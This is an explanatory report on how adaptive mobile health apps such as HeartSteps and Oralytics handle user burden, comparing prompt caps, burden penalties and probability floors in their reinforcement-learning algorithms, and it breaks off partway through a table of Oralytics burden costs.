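# User Burden, Safety and Engagement in Adaptive Health Systems

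## What an adaptive health system decides, and what burden means

Adaptive health systems are programmes, usually phone apps, that repeatedly decide whether and how to contact a person about their health. Some remind people to walk or brush their teeth. Others ask about cravings, or choose which patients a health worker should ring. Many learn from people's responses through reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an algorithm improves its decisions by trying actions and observing a numerical score, such as a count of steps, minutes of brushing or uses of the app. An algorithm built only to raise that score may keep contacting people after they become tired or annoyed, so designers must decide how much interruption a health gain can justify and build that limit into the software.

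Most adaptive health systems are just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs), digital health programmes that use a person's changing state to decide when and how to offer support. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* (Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as providing the right type and amount of support at the right time. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) points out that an app that waits for its user to open it relies on people to notice that they need help and to feel like asking for it, which a smoker in the middle of a craving may not do. A JITAI offers support without waiting to be asked, which is its advantage but also what can make it a nuisance.

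### One day of decisions

Marta, an imaginary office worker, wants to be more active and has installed a walking app. The app may suggest a short walk at five times each day: during the morning commute, at lunch, in mid-afternoon, during the evening commute and after dinner. Klasnja and colleagues chose these times for HeartSteps, a real walking app, because their earlier data showed that people regularly had a chance to move then. Each of these times is a decision point, when the system chooses whether and how to act.

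At a quarter past eight, Marta's phone detects that she is driving, and the app marks her as unavailable. A person is available when prompting them would be safe, feasible and ethical. The app checks availability before it considers any benefit, so it won't prompt Marta while she is driving, even if a prompt would be predicted to lead to a very long walk. HeartSteps also sent no prompts to people who were driving or already walking, and it had a snooze button that stopped prompts for 2, 4, 8 or 12 hours.

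By half past twelve Marta is at her desk. The app bases its decision on the state, which here includes the time, the weather, her steps so far and what she did after yesterday's messages. Her phone collects most of this without any effort from her, but some systems have to ask. Dowling, Rodda and Merkouris (2023), in *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions*, describe an app that asks people about their cravings and confidence at three semi-random times a day and offers an exercise when the answers indicate risk, so its users have to do some work before they get any help.

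The action is what the app then does. Marta's app can send a message or send nothing. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (2025) describes a stop-smoking study with three choices every two hours: suggest a low-effort coping strategy, suggest a more effortful one, or send nothing. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) also includes "no intervention" as an option. The policy is the rule that turns the state into an action, or into a probability for each action. "Send a message after 50 minutes of sitting" is a policy, and so is "send one with probability 0.4 whenever she is available".

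The app sends its lunchtime message, and Marta is active for 14 minutes in the following hour. That number is the reward, the quantity the algorithm is built to maximise. The utility is the broader, longer-term benefit the app's designers want for her, such as a lasting habit and a healthier heart. Researchers similarly distinguish proximal outcomes, which they measure soon after a prompt, from distal outcomes, the lasting results the programme is meant to improve. In HeartSteps, the proximal outcome of a suggestion was steps in the next 60 minutes, and the distal outcome was 150 minutes of moderate activity a week. The design rests on the assumption that the small results add up to the large one. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) treats whether they do as a separate question, which success on the short-term measure does not settle.

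### How the system learns what a prompt does

Marta might have walked at lunch anyway, so researchers measure what a message adds by running a micro-randomised trial, in which they randomise each participant again at every decision point. The first HeartSteps trial lasted 42 days, with 210 decision points per person. Because each participant supplies moments with and without a message, the design needs few people. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would be enough to detect a small effect (a tenth of a standard deviation) if people were available half the time, and 33 if they were available 70% of the time. A 50% chance of a suggestion at each decision point would have given the most statistical power, but they chose 40%, about two suggestions a day, to limit the burden on participants.

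Such a trial can measure effects only when people are available, which hides some of the burden. A participant who dislikes the messages can keep pressing snooze and remain in the trial while contributing almost nothing to the estimate. By the last weeks, the average effect may mainly reflect participants who still tolerate the app. Klasnja and colleagues therefore advise estimating how the effect changes over time and studying what predicts changes in availability.

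A learning system also revises its own probabilities as data come in. Mobile health systems usually use a bandit algorithm for this, according to *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022). A contextual bandit picks the action with the best expected immediate reward in the current state and ignores later effects. It must still try actions whose rewards are uncertain. A common method is Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far.

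Suppose Marta took a walk after 3 of her first 10 lunchtime messages, and on 2 of 10 lunchtimes without one. If the algorithm initially treated every success rate as equally likely for both actions, these data imply a 68% probability that a message works better than silence, and the algorithm sends one with that probability. (In practice, it draws a plausible success rate at random for each action and takes the action with the higher draw, which gives the same probability.) More data will usually push this probability towards 0 or 1. Until then, the algorithm sends some messages largely to learn, and Marta bears the burden. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, treat it as a central difficulty of the field that the risk of harming people, burdening them or driving them away limits how much an algorithm can experiment.

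A bandit also treats Thursday's lunchtime as if Wednesday's messages had no influence on it. Gazi and colleagues think this assumption is unlikely to hold when one person receives a long series of interventions. Designers often accept it because, as Švihrová and colleagues explain, a bandit adapts faster when each user supplies little data. A prompt's delayed effect is its influence on later behaviour. This effect can be welcome, as when someone ignores a suggestion to walk to a salad bar but remembers it the next day and goes. Designers more often worry about unwelcome delayed effects.

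### Interruption, effort, habituation, dropout

Burden is the effort, interruption and annoyance that an intervention imposes on its user. These don't always occur together. Marta can dismiss a buzz in one second and still lose her train of thought, whereas a long breathing exercise offered on a quiet evening takes effort but interrupts nothing. Habituation is a weakening response to repeated prompts. It need not feel unpleasant, since she may just have stopped noticing the sound. Dropout means leaving the programme altogether. People who stay enrolled but stop using the app are non-users. Some of them have reached their goal and kept up the behaviour, which self-tracking researchers call "happy abandonment".

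These conditions look alike in the data. The trial protocol *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* (2026) randomises three kinds of reminder at each mealtime. A change in the reminders' effect over the study will be treated as possible habituation or fatigue, though the two would call for different remedies. In the talk *Designing User-Centered Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions*, Klasnja (2014) proposed looking for declines in app use and changes in how people respond to notifications, and also asking people directly. One mock-up adds a "Don't Bug Me" button to a reminder about sitting. Pressing it signals annoyance and also relieves it by pausing the reminders for two hours, the rest of the day or the rest of the week.

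Klasnja also pointed out that how burdensome a prompt feels depends partly on how useful the person thinks it is, and that more burdensome interventions can work better, at least in the short term. Both points complicate any attempt to minimise burden.

*Understanding Disengagement in Just-in-Time Mobile Health Interventions* (Park and Lee, 2023) takes the closest look at how people turn away from such prompts. Park and Lee gave 54 students at two Korean universities an app that sounded an alarm after 50 minutes of sitting. A student who then walked 100 steps within ten minutes earned about ten US cents. The rule was fixed rather than learned. Students chose one of three nine-hour windows for the alarms and received about four a day over eight weeks. Park and Lee measured each student's self-control and proneness to boredom, and sorted the students into three groups.

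| Students | App uses a day, week 1 | App uses a day, week 8 | Alarms followed, week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (54) | 4.21 | 1.49 | 53% | 16% | 22% |
| High self-control, low boredom (12) | 4.35 | 2.22 | 53% | 34% | 63% |
| Middle on both (23) | 4.28 | 1.77 | 52% | 14% | 14% |
| Low self-control, high boredom (19) | 4.03 | 0.68 | 54% | 7% | 7% |

All three groups started at the same level and received similar numbers of alarms, but by the eighth week one group followed nine times as many as another. In the first group, app engagement, meaning use of the app itself, did not track behaviour. These students used the app half as much as at the start but followed the alarm more often. The 3,024 daily step records are exactly 54 students times 56 days, so nobody seems to have dropped out, and counting only dropouts would have revealed no problem.

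Interviews with 30 of the students gave four main reasons for disengaging:

- **Boredom and habituation.** The sound and the message never changed, and one student described becoming "numb to the alarms".
- **Bad timing.** An alarm broke one student's concentration during a practice exam. After several such experiences the student was irritated, and then ignored the alarms.
- **Distrust.** Nine students found that the step count varied with the situation. Others had an alarm arrive while they were already up fetching water, or earned a success they had not intended.
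- **Low rewards.** Some saw how little money had built up and lost interest, and Park and Lee suspect that the payments had crowded out the wish to be healthy.

Sending fewer or better-timed prompts would clearly ease only the first two. Reducing distrust requires better sensing and a clearer explanation of how the app works.

Among the students who came back, one planned the working day around the alarm as if it were a school bell. Another felt ashamed of the unread alarms in the notification list and resolved to do better. Park and Lee consider this helpful self-reflection. It may have been, but shame is also a burden on the user, and a count of followed alarms would show only the success.

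The study had no group without alarms, so it cannot separate the effect of repetition from the fading novelty of any new app. The students had volunteered to change their habits and were paid $70 to take part. The differences between the groups are associations, because researchers cannot randomly assign people a level of self-control.

### Three ways to put burden into the software

A designer can represent the fatigue that prompts cause in three ways. The first is a cap, a fixed limit on how often the system may act, whatever the expected benefit. *Model Predictive Control approach to adaptive messaging intervention for physical activity* (2021) combines several caps, drawing on participants' feedback: no more than one text message in 30 minutes, a maximum number of messages over the whole period, and a limit on a weighted total, in which a message may count for more at some times than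 at others.

A burden penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward, or a threshold that a prompt's expected benefit must exceed. The toothbrushing app Oralytics uses one as a proxy for the later harm of sending a message, which its bandit algorithm would otherwise ignore.

The third way is to include fatigue in the state and let the algorithm learn how much it matters. *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions* (2017) simulates walkers who get frustrated when suggestions come too often and go back to sitting. The state includes their level of disengagement, and a higher level means more sedentary time. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024), written for a planned version of HeartSteps, uses daily app engagement similarly, because users tend to disengage when notifications are too frequent. An earlier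 version of HeartSteps tracked "dosage", a measure of recent prompting.

Learning the effect instead of guessing it has two weaknesses. First, a plain bandit with a fatigue variable will send Marta fewer prompts once she is tired, because prompts then achieve less, but it will not hold back today to keep her from being tired tomorrow. That requires an algorithm that also accounts for how today's prompts affect later rewards. Second, even such an algorithm counts burden only where it lowers the reward. If Marta is thoroughly irritated but keeps walking, the learned penalty for irritating her is zero. A cap on prompts still protects her, and so does a burden penalty if the designers set it with her irritation in mind.

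### A cap and a price compared

Let $b_t$ be the extra minutes of activity expected from a prompt at decision point $t$, and let $a_t$ be 1 if the app sends it and 0 if not. With a cap of $B$ prompts, the app has to solve

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t b_t a_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t a_t \le B .$$

The priced version drops the limit and charges $\lambda$ minutes for every prompt:

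$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (b_t - \lambda)\, a_t\Big] .$$

If one prompt does not change the value of the next, the solution to the version with a penalty of $\lambda$ per prompt is to send a prompt whenever $b_t > \lambda$.

Marta is driving at the first of her five decision points, which leaves four possible prompts. On Monday, a prompt would add 12 minutes at lunch, 5 in mid-afternoon, 8 in the early evening and 2 after dinner. On Tuesday she is busy, and prompts at those times would add 5, 4, 3 and 2 minutes.

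| | Possible gains, largest first | Cap of two a day | Price of 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12, 8, 5, 2 | two prompts, 20 minutes | two prompts, 20 minutes |
| Tuesday | 5, 4, 3, 2 | two prompts, 9 minutes | no prompts |

The two rules agree on Monday. On Tuesday, the cap lets the app interrupt Marta twice for a total gain of 9 minutes, because it limits the number of prompts without testing whether each is worth sending. The other rule, which requires a prompt to gain more than 6 minutes, sends none. Any threshold between 5 and 8 minutes would have sent exactly two prompts on Monday, but sending two on Tuesday requires a threshold between 3 and 4. A daily cap therefore works like a threshold that falls on the days when prompts are least useful. In this example, a fixed threshold of 6 minutes gives the same result as a budget of two prompts for both days together.

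The cap is also harder to apply as the day unfolds. In mid-afternoon on Monday the app has no information about the better chance to come, and if it uses its two prompts at the first opportunities, it gains 17 minutes instead of 20. The price rule avoids this problem because it needs only the current estimate. *Contextual Bandits with Budgeted Information Reveal* (2023) addresses the problem for patients who fail to complete self-reports, where the system has a limited budget of expensive nudges. It uses a primal-dual algorithm, which manages the budget through an internal price, and proves that the algorithm achieves at least a certain fraction of what a planner with perfect foresight could. One factor in that fraction approaches $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, as the budget grows, and the other depends on the problem.

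Suppose that on Wednesday the four prompts would add 20, 15, 12 and 9 minutes. The cap still allows only two. With a penalty of 6 minutes per prompt, the app sends all four, because each adds more than 6 minutes and the penalty doesn't rise with each interruption. A large enough benefit will always outweigh a finite penalty, but a cap limits the number of prompts however large the benefit is.

The choice between a cap on interruptions and a penalty for each one is partly technical, but it also determines what Marta is owed. A cap entitles her to some peace regardless of what the app predicts. With a penalty, the app can interrupt her whenever it expects enough extra minutes of activity, and someone else has usually decided how many are enough. There is a fair case for this trade, since Marta signed up for it and gets the benefit as well as the annoyance. A cap can also withhold help that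 a user needs. In a gambling app, the craving that leads to a relapse may come after the cap has been reached, when the app can no longer respond.

However, $b_t$ is an estimate, often from a few weeks of noisy data. If the app overestimates the benefit of its messages, it will send more of them under a per-message penalty, while a cap limits the damage. A cap is also easy to explain to users, who can check that the app keeps to it. Nor will a single penalty suit people as different as Park and Lee's students. If it suits those who used the alarm as a school bell, it will be far too low for those who had stopped noticing it.

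Designers can combine the two, using a penalty on each prompt to screen out those of little value and a cap in case the estimates are wrong. They can let Marta adjust either one. Driving should be handled separately, as an availability condition, because no expected gain in minutes should justify sending a message to someone at the wheel. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* asks designers to report availability conditions and burden constraints as part of the policy, rather than as implementation details, so that other people can examine them.

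## HeartSteps: estimating the later cost of each activity prompt

HeartSteps, the walking app that supplied Marta's five decision points, has gone through a series of trials since 2015. In the first, researchers sent prompts at fixed random rates to measure their effect, which faded within weeks. For the next version, the team built a learning algorithm that estimates how much each prompt will reduce later activity and sends fewer prompts when that reduction is large.

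### The first trial and its fading effect

The first trial enrolled 44 sedentary adults for 42 days, and 37 completed it. Participants chose their own five decision points, at least 90 minutes apart (*Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, 2024). At each point, the app randomly chose one of three options: a suggestion to walk for two to five minutes (probability 0.3), an anti-sedentary suggestion to move for a minute or two (0.3), or nothing (0.4).

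According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020), the team kept its target of about two suggestions a day but raised the chance of sending one at each decision point from the planned 40% to 60%. On average, someone who is always available would get three a day, and someone available two-thirds of the time would get two. The team also measured steps over 30 minutes instead of the planned 60, because an hour of ordinary walking could have made it hard to detect the effect of standing up for a minute.

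People took 253 steps on average in the half hour after a decision point. A suggestion of either kind added 35 steps (14%), an effect that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Walking suggestions added 59 steps on average (24%), while anti-sedentary suggestions had no detectable effect. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that a walking suggestion added 271 steps at the start of the study, more than doubling the count, but had no detectable effect by day 29.

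The day 29 figure is less certain than it looks because it assumes that the effect declined in a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line that starts at 107% and averages 24% over 42 days reaches zero at about day 29, whatever happened in the individual weeks, and from then on it predicts that suggestions reduce walking. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects* therefore examines whether the decline was a straight line and whether it differed between weekdays and weekends.

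The team had registered a shrinking effect as one of its hypotheses, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Micro-randomized Trial of HeartSteps, an mHealth Intervention for Increasing Physical Activity*. The cause of the decline is harder to establish, because step counts can't distinguish habituation from annoyance or fading novelty. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a more direct measure, and a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah lists them as a secondary outcome. The second trial's entry, also on Syfrah, lists only steps and minutes of activity, so that trial had no registered outcome for burden.

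### How the second version decides

The second and third trials ran in Seattle between 2019 and early 2021, with adults newly diagnosed with stage 1 hypertension, a mild form of high blood pressure. The second was planned to last 90 days and the third 270, according to Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*. Both trials used the algorithm set out in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019). According to Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) in *Did we personalize?*, each participant first wore a Fitbit for a week without the app, then spent a week receiving suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25. After that, the algorithm set the probability separately for each person.

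Suppose Marta is in the trial. The app still checks her availability first, and if she is driving, it sends nothing and makes no random draw.

If she is available, the software estimates the immediate benefit of a suggestion. The reward is the logarithm of her steps in the next 30 minutes, so going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A linear regression predicts it:

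$$R_t = g(S_t)^\top \alpha + A_t\, f(S_t)^\top \beta + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $S_t$ is the state, $A_t$ is 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if not, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The first term predicts how much Marta would walk without a suggestion, based on factors such as the temperature and her recent steps. The second term is what a suggestion adds, which depends on her location, how much her activity at that time of day has varied over the past week, how much she used the app the day before, and how heavily the app has been prompting her. The weights in $\beta$ are uncertain, so the algorithm uses a bell curve of plausible benefits, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and updates it every night.

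The measure of recent prompting is the dosage, $X_t$. It fades by 5% from one decision point to the next and rises by one if the app has sent any suggestion in between:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the app sent a suggestion} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the app prompted Marta at every decision point, her dosage would climb from zero to 4.5 after one day and 16.7 after a week. It would level off near 20, where the 5% that fades each time equals the one unit each prompt adds. Each prompt's contribution halves in about 13.5 decision points, or 2.7 days. Dosage depends only on past prompts, so two people with the same prompt history have the same dosage even if one of them enjoyed every message.

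To make the bandit take later responses into account, the HeartSteps team added a small decision model in which dosage is the only thing that prompts change. Let $V(x)$ be the total reward the model predicts from the next decision point onwards if her dosage then stands at $x$, and let $\gamma$ be a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A prompt now leaves her at $0.95x + 1$, and silence leaves her at $0.95x$. In outline, then, the future reward lost by sending is

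$$\eta(x) = \gamma\,\big[\,V(0.95x) - V(0.95x + 1)\,\big].$$

A rough calculation illustrates the size of $\eta$. One prompt adds 1 to the dosage at the next decision point, 0.95 at the one after, 0.90 at the one after that, and so on, for a total of 20. Suppose each unit of dosage lowers the benefit of a later prompt by 0.008, and the app will prompt at half of the later decision points. Ignoring $\gamma$, a prompt now lowers the total benefit of later prompts by 0.008 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.08, which is $\eta$. If each unit lowered the benefit by 0.02, $\eta$ would be 0.20. If dosage did not lower the benefit at all, $\eta$ would be zero and the algorithm would be an ordinary bandit.

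$\eta$ is a burden cost used as a threshold, like the fixed 6 minutes in Marta's earlier example, but it is estimated from data and changes with her dosage. Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, instead subtracts its burden cost from the reward. The sources disagree about how personalized $\eta$ was. Ghosh and colleagues write that it was recalculated nightly, whereas Gazi and colleagues write that researchers estimated the later cost once, from the pooled data of the first trial. A cost estimated from other people's data would be too low for someone who tires quickly.

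The app sends a suggestion with the probability that its immediate benefit exceeds $\eta$. This is Thompson sampling with the threshold raised from zero:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \eta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Take an estimated benefit of 0.10, which is roughly 10% more steps, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If $\eta$ is zero, the estimate sits two standard deviations above the threshold and $p$ is 0.98. With $\eta$ at 0.08 it falls to 0.66, and with $\eta$ at 0.20 to 0.02.

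The software then moves extreme probabilities back towards the middle. *Personalized HeartSteps* sets a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.8. The rule intended for the trial, which Ghosh and colleagues give in an appendix, has a higher floor and a different shape:

$$h(p) = \min\{\,0.8,\; 0.2 + 1.6\,\max(p - 0.5,\, 0)\,\}.$$

| Later cost $\eta$ | Chance that the benefit exceeds it | Sending probability, 2019 limits | Sending probability, trial rule |
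|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Under the trial rule, a prompt that has no better than an even chance of being worth its cost goes out 20% of the time. Compared with the 2019 limits, this rule sends fewer prompts when the evidence is mixed but twice as many when the evidence is clearly against prompting. (For a small number of users, the team changed the rule partway through.)

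Neither version is a cap in the sense used earlier. Someone who is always available and whose probability stays at 0.8 all day gets all five suggestions on about one day in three.

### Prompting people when the estimates advise against it

Because of the floor, an available user still receives some prompts that do more harm than good by the algorithm's own estimates. The harm from each is mild, some lost steps and an unwanted buzz, but it adds up. For someone who is always available, a floor of 0.1 means one such prompt every two days, or about 45 over 90 days. A floor of 0.2 means one a day, or about 270 over the longer trial. The 0.2 floor also keeps the dosage from activity suggestions at around 4, so a user who would otherwise get no prompts never gets a full rest by the model's own measure.

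One reason for the floor is that it lets the algorithm correct its mistakes. Suppose Marta has flu the week the algorithm takes over. She ignores every suggestion, so the estimated benefit drops sharply. Without the floor, the algorithm would stop sending suggestions and then collect no evidence that she had recovered.

The other reason for the limits is statistical. To compare moments with and without a prompt, analysts commonly weight each moment by one divided by the probability of what happened. A prompt sent with probability 0.02 then counts 50 times, so one unusual moment can change the result substantially. At 0.1 it counts ten times, and at 0.2 five times. If the probability is zero, there is no prompted moment to compare. Gazi and colleagues accept that the limits probably reduced the short-term benefit to participants, in return for data more useful for designing the next version.

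That trade is easier to defend because all the participants gave written consent and an ethics board at Kaiser Permanente Washington approved the study. It is also easier to defend because an estimate of harm based on a few dozen noisy half-hour step counts may be wrong.

There is also some evidence that later users benefit. In *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built simulated users for testing algorithms before real people use them. After training on data from the second and third trials, the simulation reproduced the behaviour of people in the fourth trial more faithfully than simpler simulators did. This makes testing more realistic, but it doesn't show that anyone's health improved. Xu and colleagues also show how much behaviour can differ between groups. The Seattle participants walked most around midday, while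 walking in the fourth trial, held in Southern California after the start of the pandemic, peaked in the morning and late afternoon.

One objection to the floor is that Marta agreed to a random draw before anyone knew whether prompts would help her. That was reasonable to ask on the first day, but by the sixth month the algorithm may have strong evidence that they don't. The floor is also unfair because it most burdens the users who gain least from the app, mainly for the sake of others. Users who respond well lose little from the floor because the app would prompt them often anyway, though the ceiling withholds at least one in five prompts that would probably help them.

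Participants could stop the prompts with HeartSteps' do-not-disturb setting, and the app treated the hours when the setting was on as unavailable. This only partly answers the objection, because people who are tired of the app still have to manage it themselves.

A fixed floor is also crude. Designers could lower it as evidence about a person accumulates, or limit the total number of prompts sent purely to learn. They could also tell a user that the suggestions don't seem to be helping and ask whether to continue. A floor of 0.1 seems defensible for a 90-day trial of phone messages among consenting adults, but a floor of 0.2 for nine months needs a stronger argument than the general usefulness of data. In a commercial app whose data no researcher will analyse, only the first reason for the floor would remain, and a brief test every few weeks would serve that purpose almost as well.

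### Simulations, a pilot and a test for luck

Before the second trial, the team tested the algorithm on simulated users built from the first trial's data. *Personalized HeartSteps* reports that the version with $\eta$ collected more reward than a plain Thompson sampling bandit. The simulation shows that $\eta$ helps people who tire in the way the simulated users do, but the first trial's data were a poor match for the second trial's participants. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the differences: the first trial took place in Michigan, used a different activity tracker, did not include the hypertension patients whom the second would recruit, and did not measure app engagement.

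In a later pilot with eight real users, one still received prompts too often. Eight people are too few to estimate how common this would be, but the case shows that a rule that is sensible on average can fail an individual.

Ghosh and colleagues used the full trial data to test whether the algorithm had learned anything real about individual users. Because the algorithm acts partly at random, it can produce convincing patterns by luck. A few good responses in the first days raise the estimated effect of prompts, and the resulting graph seems to show something about that user. The researchers simulated each user as if prompts made no difference, reran the algorithm 500 times, and checked how often patterns as striking as the real ones appeared.

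The trial data covered 91 users, of whom 63 had enough usable days for the main test. For 18 of the 63, the algorithm's forecast pointed in the same direction on at least 90% of days. About 20% of the simulated trials produced a count at least as high, so 18 is not unusually high.

However, 17 of the 18 had forecasts that consistently favoured prompting, more than in any of the 500 simulated trials. Only one had forecasts consistently against it, fewer than in any simulated trial. A long run of favourable forecasts therefore probably reflected something true about the user, but a long run of unfavourable ones could easily have been luck.

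This supports the floor somewhat, because an algorithm that was allowed to stop prompting people would sometimes do so by accident. It also suggests that few participants received prompts for months while their forecast stayed unfavourable. However, the test left out 28 of the 91 users, mainly because they had too few days when they were available and their data were complete. Anyone who had silenced the app in irritation would tend to be in that group.

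Ghosh and colleagues then looked at whether the algorithm had learned when to prompt each person. The forecasts differed consistently for 39 of 60 users depending on whether their activity at that time of day had been unusually variable, and for 7 of 12 users depending on location. Both counts were higher than in any simulated trial. App engagement made a consistent difference for only 4 of 43 users, fewer than chance produced in the simulations. Engagement was the feature most likely to detect that someone was drifting away from the app, and the team had expected it to matter. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that it may need a new definition.

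The test assumes that the regression is correct and that its weights stay constant for 90 days. The second assumption is questionable for HeartSteps because the effect of suggestions in the first trial disappeared within a month.

### The other messages, and the trials since

The app sent participants anti-sedentary messages as well as activity suggestions. The team limited these messages differently, aiming for an average of 1.5 a day to reduce burden. Every five minutes during a 12-hour window, the software checked whether the person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. If so, and if the person was available, it might send a message. The availability rules included a rest period, so the software sent no anti-sedentary message within an hour of any other notification.

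Spreading 1.5 messages evenly was difficult because the number of sedentary moments was unknown. If the team had known that a four-hour block would contain 20 of them, it could have given each a probability of 0.5/20, or 0.025. Instead, an algorithm revised the probabilities during each block. Meng and colleagues checked its record for 82 participants over 9,423 days, in which it sent 10,137 messages, a little more than one a day. They conclude that it met the target on average across participants but not for every individual. A limit on the average gives the people who receive the most messages less protection than a cap would.

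Meng and colleagues also mention that the software saved whether a person was unavailable, but not why. The reason could be a recent burst of activity, a disconnected watch, a notification in the past hour, or the do-not-disturb setting. Researchers studying burden therefore can't use that record to tell how often participants were unavailable because they had turned on do-not-disturb rather than because of a disconnected watch.

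The fourth trial followed 79 overweight adults in Southern California for a year each, between 2020 and 2022. Its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, responds to fatigue more directly, by having the app send fewer prompts when someone stops reacting to them. This needs no estimate of later cost, but it begins only after the person has disengaged. Research on how engagement and walking interact in that trial has so far drawn mostly on the more committed participants. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* models ten people, chosen partly because they were missing less than 40% of their key data.

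A newer trial, ADAPT, tests HeartSteps with cardiac rehabilitation patients over about three months. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a schedule with two decision points a day for activity suggestions instead of five, each with a 0.5 probability of a suggestion. A morning message and a planning prompt each have the same probability once a day, so patients receive an average of two randomised contacts a day, plus daily and weekly surveys. The probabilities are fixed, as in the first trial. The data will provide starting estimates for another learning algorithm, which estimates the long-run value of a prompt directly, whereas the earlier algorithm added a threshold to a bandit.

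The reward is changing as well. Gazi, Gao and colleagues explain in their digital-twins paper that the next version will aim to improve how people feel about physical activity, because recent evidence links lasting change more closely to those feelings than to short bursts of walking. The team has redesigned the walking suggestions to go with something pleasant. A prompt that irritated Marta but got her out of her chair was a success under the old reward, but could count as a failure under the new one if the irritation made her feel worse about walking. The app will have to ask people how they feel, though, and those questions are also a burden. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) simulates that burden with HeartSteps data.

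## Oralytics: subtracting a burden cost from the reward

The designers of Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, chose a value for the later burden of a prompt themselves, whereas the HeartSteps team estimated it from data. The Oralytics method works with an ordinary bandit and needs little data, but it protects users only if the designers have correctly guessed when people tire of messages.

### Two decisions a day

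Oralytics is for people at risk of dental disease. Each participant gets an electric toothbrush that records how long and how hard they brush, and an app that displays the results. An algorithm decides whether to send a prompt twice a day, before their usual morning and evening brushing times. This gives 140 decision points per person over 70 days and limits prompts to two a day.

An algorithm that plans ahead has to learn how today's prompt affects both today's brushing and the person's response tomorrow. In *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) expected 140 noisy observations per person to give such poor estimates of the later effects that a planning algorithm might learn little during the trial. A bandit has fewer quantities to estimate and is more stable to run. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*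 (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that stability mattered because the team had to register the algorithm in advance and could not freely change it during the trial.

The team also trained one policy on everyone's data instead of a separate policy for each person. Its decisions for each person depend only on the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompting and whether the person opened the app the day before. Someone who hated the messages could change the policy only slightly, because they were one of about 70 people supplying data.

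### A score for brushing

The utility the designers had in mind was long-term oral health. They turned it into a score for each brushing session:

$$Q_t = \min(B_t - P_t,\ 180),$$

where $B_t$ is the brushing time in seconds and $P_t$ is the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. Someone who brushes for 150 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 130. Four minutes of gentle brushing scores 180, the same as three minutes, so the algorithm gains nothing by encouraging people to over-brush. Dentists recommend two minutes, which means that the score still rises for a minute beyond their advice.

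The score ignores how evenly people brush, so three minutes on one side of the mouth would count as a perfect session. The toothbrush could measure evenness only when its owner stood close enough to the docking station, and in an earlier pilot the measurement was missing from about 18% of sessions. The trial's registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), lists a main outcome that also covers how much of the mouth people brush.

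### The deduction for recent prompting

The reward is the brushing score minus a burden cost, $R_t = Q_t - C_t$. If the app stays silent, $C_t$ is zero. If it sends a prompt, the 2022 version in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* has

$$C_t = 100 \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\bar B_t > 111 \text{ and } \bar A_t > 0.5\big] + 100 \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\bar A_t > 0.8\big],$$

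where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $\bar B_t$ is the person's average brushing score over the last 14 decision points, which make up a week, and $\bar A_t$ is the share of those decision points at which the app sent a prompt. Both averages favour recent events, so the latest decision point counts for 11% and the oldest for 4%.

The first part of the cost applies to good brushers who have received prompts at more than about half of recent decision points. The second applies to anyone who has received them at more than about 80%. The threshold of 111 seconds is the median brushing time in an earlier study, ROBAS 2. It is hard to meet because missed sessions count as zero. Someone who brushes for exactly two minutes but skips one session in ten averages 108 seconds.

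The table below shows the burden cost of sending a prompt to each of four users. The last column uses the lower weights, 80 and 40, that the team chose for the eventual trial.

| User | Recent brushing | Recent prompting | Cost, 2022 weights | Cost, trial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good brusher | 130 | 0.60 | 100 | 80 |
| Poor brusher | 60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
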